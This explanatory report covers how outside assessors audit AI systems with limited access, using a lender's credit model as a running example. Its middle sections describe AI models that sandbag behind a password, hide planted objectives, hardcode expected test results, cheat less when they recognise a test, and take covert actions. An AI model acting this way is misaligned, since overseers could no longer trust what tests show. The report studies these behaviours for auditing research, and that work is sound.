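# Auditing AI systems with limited access to their internals: evidence bundles, trace links and structured assessment

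## What outside assessors can see of an AI system, and why they see so little

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, and often of the organisation that built it, by someone whose conclusion other people will rely on. The assessor rarely sees everything. Suppose a financial regulator asks an assessor to judge a lender's credit-scoring model. The lender supplies a query interface, which lets the assessor submit invented loan applications and see the decisions, and a folder containing a description of the model, a fairness test report and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The lender does not supply the model itself or the loan records used to train it. The assessor must decide from these materials whether the lender's statements about the model are true, and how sure anyone should be.

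Much of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines what an organisation does, records and claims, so that others can trust its statements or know that it meets applicable standards. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the model approves men and women with the same repayment history at the same rate". Criteria are the fixed standards the assessor judges the claim against, and evidence is whatever bears on that judgement. Assurance is the confidence that the conclusion justifies, given the evidence and the assessor's access. An external assessor, or auditor, is any person or body outside the developer that judges a system this way.

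Auditors can give reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a positive statement that the claim holds, while limited assurance means only that the auditor saw nothing that contradicted it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adopts a rule from the internal audit profession that auditors with less than a minimum level of access can give only limited assurance.

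*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on AI audits, sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard, and an evaluation of risks at the level of the whole system. Most of the audits in the review had no external, independent auditor, so they would not qualify. But over 66% of them were concepts or proposals, so this finding reflects a young literature more than it does practice.

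The wording of the claim matters as much as the auditor's independence. Lenders usually publish fairness statistics for whole groups. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) treats these as a strictly weaker claim than subgroup figures, because a disparity within one subgroup can disappear in the average. Finding a disparity also does not establish its cause. Much of the gap in the paper's data reflected borrowers' unequal access to formal finance, and separating this from bias in the model requires further causal analysis.

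### Degrees of access

The usual names for degrees of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) sets out the definitions that later work has mostly kept. With black-box access, the assessor designs inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities behind each output or some of the activations (the numbers that pass between a neural network's layers). With white-box access, which is full access, the assessor can read the weights (the learned numbers that define the model), follow the activations, and fine-tune the model (train it further) to see what emerges. Weights and activations together make up the model internals. "De facto white-box" access, also defined in the paper, falls just short of white-box access. The assessor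 can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

The meanings of these labels vary, so it helps to ask what an assessor actually received. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) covers yes-or-no classifiers, for which "white-box" can mean seeing only the logit, the raw number behind a score, without access to the model's parameters. By the definitions above, that is grey-box access. The type of access still matters to the credit assessor, who can compare approval rates between groups from decisions alone but needs scores to see whether a group's members cluster just under the cut-off.

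*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, since queries yield concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. It also argues that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the interface gives auditors the same model that real applicants encounter. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

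Even with every weight of the credit model, an assessor would not know how the lender built it, and could miss that the loan records contained hardly any rural applicants. Casper and colleagues therefore add "outside-the-box" access to information about the system, such as its training data, source code, documentation and the findings of the developer's own tests. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of a US government report, adds information about governance, such as how the organisation decides to deploy or modify a system. Brundage and colleagues would also include interviews with staff.

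*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time, and includes what the level below it offers.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
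|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, also to earlier training checkpoints and to a "helpful-only" version without safety training; the model's written-out reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the model's intended behaviour; system prompt and tools; bare assertions about internal test results; a list of safeguards, with the filters' design and performance | At least 20 business days |
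| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the assessor's own data; control over how the model samples its output; log-probabilities; the safety filters' responses | Configuration of tools and data access; run-time settings; detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards an objective of the assessor's choosing; direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the datasets and their curation; design of the software that lets the model act as an agent; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

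The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as matching the Code's "best practice", AL2 its "state of the art" and AL3 its "more innovative" processes. Some publicly reported access fell short of even AL1. In 2025, two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, but they worked from public reports, so some developers may have granted more access in private.

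The scheme does not fit the lender perfectly, because a credit score has no written-out reasoning and no helpful-only version. But for the lender too, more of one kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a hidden trigger in a model can be very hard to find through queries, even for an assessor who has the full training data. The next section turns to the experimental question of how much access to the internals improves an audit in practice.

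### Why access stays narrow

Developers have reasons for limiting outside access, some better than others. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, collected the security reasons through workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the work. The paper's severity ratings draw on expert opinion, research and reported incidents, and the authors call them indicative.

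Theft of the weights is the most serious worry for a frontier developer, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk as high for read access to the internals and medium for plain querying, since a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers. The main safeguard is to bring the assessor's analysis to the model, either through an interface that runs it while the weights stay on the developer's servers or in a secure room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues think such measures, combined with legal duties on the auditor, could reduce the risk to about the level that the developer's own employees pose. Secure hardware, discussed later, can add protection. Some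 risk remains because an outsider can reconstruct parts of the model from certain intermediate numbers, and nobody has yet settled how to design an interface that is flexible enough for an audit and closed enough for the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site work the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time.

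The lender has as much reason as anyone to protect its trade secrets. These may include which data went into the system, how the developer filtered them, and what failed. An assessor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to the next. Non-disclosure agreements and need-to-know rules help, and a court can decide disputes. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score from the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, sets out the rule that a company claiming trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests. National law cannot deny access as a general rule in order to protect trade secrets. But the right of access belongs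 to the person whom the company scored, so it doesn't directly help a private assessor. Public bodies can also face limits. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a design for the supervised test environments of the EU's AI Act, allows for cases where the competent authority is not entitled to proprietary model details.

The loan files also contain personal data, and the Court's rule covers third parties' data too. Technical designs offer another way to protect this data, by separating a result from the material behind it. In *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for financial compliance checks, anyone can receive and verify a signed decision, but only authorised people can see the identity documents and case notes. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for transport systems, leaves raw logs with their owner and gives the auditor pointers to them under agreed conditions. An assessor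 who holds only the signed result can confirm that the lender issued it but not that the loan files support it, so someone with authority still has to open the files.

These safeguards take up the developer's staff time, often that of the people preparing the next release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard protocols to shorten negotiations and a single liaison to run the evaluation, but neither removes the conflict with the release schedule. A longer evaluation may delay the launch, and if the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 business days, the assessor may test a different version from the one the public gets.

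Outside assessors see little partly because few organisations have the skill to examine a frontier model, and fewer have facilities to which a developer would entrust one. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators pass a check of their own security before they get access, and that their credentials expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, and consortia for cases where no single firm has all the expertise. Aviation has long had something similar. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* notes that third-party auditors under US certification must complete training in the industry's quality standard. Accreditation can identify qualified assessors, but it does not quickly produce more of them. Security requirements strict enough to reassure developers may also exclude small university groups.

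Developers also have power over how they are assessed. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant non-public access usually do so under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether a developer has imposed a restriction for security or for its own convenience. The proposed remedies are standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. In embedded assessments, which a later section covers, outsiders work inside the company and get deeper access, similar to an employee's. Even so, developers can refuse access unless the law compels it, and assessors paid by a developer have an incentive to keep its business.

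### Bundles, trace links and structured assessment

Wider access alone would not solve the credit assessor's problem. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes access from usable evidence: auditing standards call for conclusions that rest on sufficient and appropriate evidence, and access to a model's weights does not by itself provide that. Even if the model stays closed, the developer can help by giving the assessor better evidence.

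An evidence bundle is a structured package of evidence items and check results that the assessor can examine outside the developer's systems. An evidence item is one record in support of a claim, such as a test report or a signed approval. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a machine-learning pipeline that produces a bundle as a by-product of each run, so nobody has to assemble the evidence later for an audit. A run is one identified execution of a step such as training. If the lender retrained its model in March, for example, that run would leave a machine-readable file with the model version, the data version and the fairness results for each group. The lender still decides what the pipeline records, but it decides before it knows the results.

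A trace link is a typed, recorded connection between two things. In the lender's case, one link would join the legal requirement not to discriminate to a control, which is a policy, process or technical check meant to satisfy the requirement. The control here is a fairness test before every release. A second link would join the control to the March test report. The links form a trace graph, which the assessor can search with audit queries, for example to find controls that have no evidence. *CYBERFORT* (2026), a platform for small firms under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, stores a chain of links from product risk to control to legal obligation to evidence to corrective action. In a worked example from *AspisAI* (2026), such a chain adds detail to the verdict of an access security check. The system reports coverage of only 85%, gives the cause (one database was awaiting an upgrade) and lists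 the clauses in three standards that the shortfall affects. A link records only that somebody connected a report to a requirement, so the assessor still has to read the report to learn whether it is relevant.

In a structured assessment, the assessor judges each claim against fixed criteria and records the evidence used, the finding and the confidence. For example, a criterion might require every group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The assessor writes down the claim, cites the March report and the answers to 5,000 invented applications, finds the criterion met for sex and age, and notes low confidence for ethnicity because the lender holds no data on it. A second assessor can then dispute one finding without redoing the whole assessment, and a reader can see which conclusions depend on the lender's word.

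### Whether a record is unaltered, complete and true

All of this rests on records that the developer made. An auditor has to check separately whether anyone has altered them, whether anything is missing, and whether their contents are true. Car manufacturing, which has used standardised evidence packages for decades, has had failures of all three kinds. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) compiles thirteen failures of compliance documents that became public between 2012 and 2024.

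Kobe Steel disclosed in 2017 that staff had altered inspection data for aluminium and copper, and the false certificates went to about 500 customers. Digital signatures and similar seals make later changes visible, but rules often don't require them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the British government's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026 asks public bodies for logging but not for tamper evidence. A log that its owner can edit unnoticed is weak evidence. To expose the changes at Kobe Steel, the data would have had to be sealed at the point of measurement, because a seal on the finished certificates would have protected the false figures.

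Employees at General Motors in India set aside finely tuned, cleaner engines for emissions inspections, and the company recalled 114,000 vehicles in 2013. The measurements were real, but the record left out the ordinary engines. A lender could do the same by running a fairness test on four samples of applicants and filing only the best result. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a non-compliant system passes automated checks when the damaging facts are left out. Completeness is hard to prove from the documents alone, so it is more promising to design the system to keep complete records. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes AI agents whose every outside action must pass through a checkpoint that records the action before carrying it out. The record covers only what passes through the checkpoint, so an auditor has to establish separately that no other route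 exists.

Volkswagen's papers were complete and consistent, and the test data were real. But by the company's own count, about 11 million vehicles had software that ran the full emissions controls only under official test conditions. Comparing documents could not have exposed this. University researchers raised the questions that led regulators to investigate, and the proof came from observing the cars outside the test.

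The industry's routine document checks uncovered none of the thirteen failures, and Deka and Sarkar conclude that the checking itself is at fault. Their sample doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a falsified certificate caught by a routine check would seldom become a public scandal and so would seldom appear in the sample. For failures like Volkswagen's, the conclusion holds regardless of the sample. A credit assessor could run the equivalent of a road test by collecting real decisions directly from applicants, submitting the same details through the query interface, and checking whether the answers agree.

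## Hidden-objective experiments and what access to internals adds

An assessor who finds nothing wrong with a real system cannot tell how much they missed, because nobody has a full list of the system's faults. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a second group, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it with a fixed set of tools. The organisers can measure how much each kind of access helps by varying the tools.

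### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues. The objective they planted concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later paper on the same model, describes how they planted it. They first trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. One was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Another was that reward models penalise a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training then taught the model to hide all this.

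Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report that the team that failed could only query the model through a programming interface, and contrast it with a successful team that had the weights and the training data.

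Queries were probably not enough because the flaw was designed so that each false belief affects only one kind of request. An auditor would have to ask for a recipe, notice that the chocolate in it was out of place, and connect that with something equally odd in Kotlin code. Asking the model about the flaw would not help much, since its training had prepared it for that question. An auditor with the training data could search it for whatever had taught the model these habits.

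It is harder to say which technique made the difference. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) credits interpretability tools, which turn a model's activations into something a person can read. But the losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game cannot show how much each contributed. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team. The game does show that people with deep access could find a well-hidden objective, and that a team with queries alone could miss it.

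Query-only access can vary in how much control the auditor has over the model's input. Marks's group introduced user persona sampling, in which the auditor inserts the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that conceals information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. This requires no access to internals, but the auditor must control the raw text that the model receives. *Diff Mining* later recovered traces of the hidden objective by comparing the model's next-word logits with those of another version of the model. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" stood out. In Spanish text, names of colours also appeared, which matched a planted belief about Spanish answers. An assessor with grey-box access could therefore learn a good deal if the developer also supplied a version of the model for comparison.

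### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

Human auditing teams are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of human teams, and had it audit 56 models instead of one. The main targets are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

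The researchers made four versions for each behaviour. They taught it through either sample conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. In each run, the agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then submitted ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

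| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Requires activations? | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Raw text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's answer), with the same help | No | 51.6% |
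| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the models' internals. The five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues traced some of these failures. Steering towards honesty made models confess to misconduct they had never been trained in, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. In another case, the target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label, revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent did not follow up on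 them and kept asking generic questions about puzzles. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Prefilling with a second model's help succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on that model, so access to internals was not necessary even there.

These results do not show that an ordinary chat window is enough. Prefilling and raw completion need control over the model's exact input, which a developer's public product may not offer. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might make better use of the internal evidence. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden objective, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

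Audit success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. Average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model talks about its planted bias and how well a black-box audit does. Nobody knows which training recipe produces flaws most like those that arise by accident, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) leaves open whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

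*Pando* (2026) helps to show when access to internals is useful. The benchmark controls whether a model explains its decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were misleading or missing, some white-box methods helped, but most did not.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which investigators looked for models that were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on tests unless the input contained a secret password. Cedar imitated the mistakes of a much smaller model on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other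 three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

The investigators, a blue team of similar size, had the models' full weights throughout. They could not train the models for the first 160 person-hours, and in that period they classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

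The blue team's evidence from Cedar's internals had supported the opposite conclusion, which was correct. The team had built probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations, and Cedar's scores were high on many tasks. But the probes also fired on double negatives, and the team could not establish what they were measuring, so it had no good grounds for trusting the scores and gave them little weight.

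In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could fine-tune the models. It trained a model on one correct worked answer from a test and looked for a sudden jump in the score, which would suggest that the model already had the ability. Using this method, the team identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared Maple. The training also raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 percentage points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, and its confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly. Later analysis found that training on a single example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

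Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (counting a practice round) and one blue team cannot give a detection rate. The red team deliberately trained its models to deceive, which may make them harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident. But the rules barred the red team from training its models against internal detectors, which a dishonest developer could do. The game gives an assessor negotiating access more reason to ask for fine-tuning rights and more time than for the ability to read activations.

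### Is black-box access insufficient, or the minimum?

Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access before most of these experiments. A model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and tends to find only the failures that somebody thought to look for. An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use them to search for failures. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models came from running this search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one. Fine-tuning can also bring back abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

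Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for claims that something is absent. A query can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that none exists unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. Conversations in which it doesn't are weak evidence that it never does. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier could not recover the user's politics from the model's activations, though not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

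Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur treat black-box access as the minimum. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they reply that any further access should depend on what the auditor wants to test. Training data or an architecture cannot replace queries, because the same data or architecture can yield many different models. Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that queries are sometimes insufficient, for example to establish what a developer intended. The main disagreement is that Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever people want more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur want the auditor to state a hypothesis first and then request the access needed to test it.

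In this framework, f is the model and g(f) measures how far it exceeds a limit, so the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. If a lender's approval rates for two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points, g(f) is the gap between those rates minus 0.05. The auditor chooses a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence would be very unlikely if it were true. The auditor also has to state assumptions about where the test cases come from and a tolerance for error, often 5%.

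Whether the auditor presumes compliance or non-compliance can decide the verdict. Suppose the limit on the gap in approval rates between two groups is 5 points. An assessor submits 1,000 invented applications for each group, and the lender's model approves 60% of one and 52% of the other. The gap is 8 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it exceeds the limit by about 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.64 that a 5% error tolerance requires. The lender therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance, but fails on the same data if the auditor presumes non-compliance, because it would then have to show that the gap is below 5 points. With 2,000 applications per group and the same approval rates, the excess would be about 1.9 standard errors, enough to find a breach. In this case the assessor needed more queries, and access to the model's weights would have added little.

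New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not say whether auditors should presume compliance. If auditors presume compliance, an employer has a reason to release as little data as possible. A fair employer could also keep supplying data and never get a significant result, because a test cannot confirm its null hypothesis, which here is compliance.

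Two years later, Cen, Goyal and Ho tested how the value of access depends on the question. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' predictions, deeper access reduced the average error by at most 0.03, while more queries reduced it by up to 0.10. The small benefit from deeper access makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

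The result was very different when the auditor had to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues score detection from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). An auditor that saw only yes-or-no decisions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. It did better with access to the raw score and the hidden layers. In a third task, spotting lies by four large language models, the auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with both together. But when the lies were of a kind the auditor had not trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which suggests the blue team had reason to be wary of its probes.

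The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, so the exact figures won't transfer to a real lender. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) gives the general pattern some support. In it, a language model with a calculator and query access carried out a routine audit of medical prediction networks from start to finish. It also reported the networks' noise as faithfully as their real structure, so someone still had to judge which findings mattered.

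### What 3,000 clean queries can prove

Suppose an assessor sends a model n independent queries, drawn the same way as real requests, and sees no failure. Let p be the probability of failure on any one query. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

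After 3,000 clean queries, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. Lowering that bound to one failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million clean queries. In Cen and Alur's terms, the 3,000-query test presumes non-compliance. Its null hypothesis is that the model fails at least 0.1% of the time, and 3,000 clean answers are just enough to reject it.

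The formula holds only if the queries resemble real use and the model behaves the same way under test as in use. An assessor who searches for failures with unusually difficult prompts may learn more from finding none, but the formula's number does not apply to that result.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test queries and never fails on those, but fails at rate q on the other test queries and in real use. The failure rate in the test is then (1 − r) × q, and the bound on q after n clean answers becomes 3 / (n × (1 − r)). If the model recognises 80% of the queries, 3,000 clean answers are consistent with a real failure rate of up to 0.5%, or 50,000 failures in 10 million uses. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean answers can bound q.

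The 80% figure is realistic. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, so an assessor who relied on disclosure would usually miss that the model had recognized the evaluation.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An auditor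 whose prompts included such a line would measure a rate of 7% however many queries they sent. The post describes a few days' work and presents its results as tentative, and the comparison covers a single, rather artificial task.

A test can overstate a model's failure rate as well as understate it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. A correct description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

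Measuring test awareness is easier than measuring its effect. Using internal readouts, Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

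Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, bases its case on the problem that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider with ordinary query access cannot make such edits. Reading the reasoning is not enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%.

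Apollo therefore asks for access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's test awareness by altering its activations, outside evaluators should get an equivalent control. More generally, they should get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

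Apollo earns its income from such evaluations and would benefit from the access it recommends, but its central point is sound. An auditor can add a line to a prompt, as peralice did, but doing so cannot remove a suspicion that the model has formed by itself. Apollo goes too far in advising evaluators to assume that awareness always materially affects black-box results, since Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from merely mentioning the evaluation. An evaluator who gets the activations will also have the same problem as the blue team, which is deciding whether to believe a probe.

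Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that hides one throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They also accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify this alone. They consider behavioural tests often adequate for more limited claims, such as those about demographic bias, and such claims make up much of what the credit assessor has to judge. A credit-scoring model cannot recognise a test, but the 3/n bound still holds only if the query interface gives the assessor the same model that decides real applications.

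## The conformance matrix, which links requirements to bundles of evidence

Assessors who cannot inspect a model directly depend on the records the developer hands over and on how well the developer has organised them. *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (Goncalves and Correia, 2026) proposes a way to organise these records. Goncalves and Correia, who are from a Portuguese naval research centre, assume that assessors may see little of a system's internals and therefore need evidence they can take away. They think audits often fail because nobody can connect the documents, even when they all exist. For example, a lender may have a fairness report and a list of its legal duties, but no record of which duty the report addresses or which version of the model it describes.

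The design centres on a conformance matrix, a table that links each requirement to the controls that meet it, and each control to its evidence. People can read it as a spreadsheet, and software can read it as structured data. "Dual-flow" refers to two pipelines that run side by side. The technical pipeline prepares data, then trains, deploys and monitors the model. At each stage it passes files to the compliance pipeline, which checks them against the matrix and can stop the next stage from starting. Both pipelines label their files with the same run identifier, so anyone can later match a check to the training run it covered.

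### From a legal requirement to a corrective action

The lender from the earlier sections serves as a worked example. Its identifiers, dates and figures are invented, but the identifiers follow the preprint's patterns.

The chain begins with a normative requirement, a single duty taken from a law or policy. The lender's requirement, NR-EQL-001, is that it must not discriminate against loan applicants because of their sex, age or ethnicity. Laws are rarely written as single duties, so someone has to divide them up. Goncalves and Correia ask that person to write down the interpretation they used.

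A control objective turns the duty into something a person can check. The lender chooses CO-FAIR-001, which requires every group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Most of the legal judgement in the matrix goes into this step. A court might find discrimination even if the lowest group's rate is 85% of the highest, and no search of the matrix would reveal the problem. An assessor should therefore read the link between the duty and the control objective first.

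The control is what the lender does. CTRL-EQL-FAIR-001 is a test of fairness by sex that the lender runs before every release on 10,000 past applications kept out of the training data. The lender also records who is responsible for the test, how often it runs and how it might fail.

An evidence specification defines in advance what counts as enough evidence for the control. EVD-FAIR-001 requires a report with the number of applicants and approvals in each group, the version of the test data, the name of a reviewer from outside the modelling team, and a ratio of at least 0.80.

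The evidence item is the record that one particular run produced. In March the lender trained a model in RUN-2603, with the test report recorded as EI-2603-001. The model approved 2,080 of 4,000 women (52%) and 3,600 of 6,000 men (60%), so the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's was 0.867.

Before release, the model has to pass a gate, GATE-RELEASE-001, which compares the evidence with the specification. The decision record, DR-2603-001, contains the result, the reasons for it and the name of the person accountable. If the test had failed, the lender would have opened a nonconformity (a recorded fault) and linked it to a corrective action. It could have closed the nonconformity only after a new check had passed.

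In short form, the chain looks like this:

requirement → control objective → control → evidence specification → evidence item at a run

evidence specification → gate → decision record

nonconformity → corrective action

Software can search the chain for breaks, such as a gate with no decision record. The matrix takes its terms from two published vocabularies, the Data Privacy Vocabulary and the AI Risk Ontology, so that teams use the same words for the same things.

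Goncalves and Correia fill in four sample rows, two for EU data protection law and two for the EU's AI Act (covered in a later section). To show that a system uses no more personal data than it needs, for instance, a developer must supply the list of data fields, a record of how it processed them, a hash with a timestamp, and a reviewer's signature. A gate checks these before anyone can use the dataset. Goncalves and Correia do not claim that the matrix covers either law completely.

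### What a bundle contains

The assessor receives the lender's fairness report in an evidence bundle. The preprint specifies the minimum fields a bundle needs, and the right-hand column below shows values invented for the lender.

| Field | What it is for | Lender's March bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle identifier | Lets other records cite the bundle | BND-2603-001 |
| Control and requirement identifiers | Connect the bundle to the duty it supports | CTRL-EQL-FAIR-001, NR-EQL-001 |
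| System identifier | Separates this system from the developer's others | LOAN-SCORE-01 |
| Run identifier | Ties the evidence to one execution | RUN-2603 |
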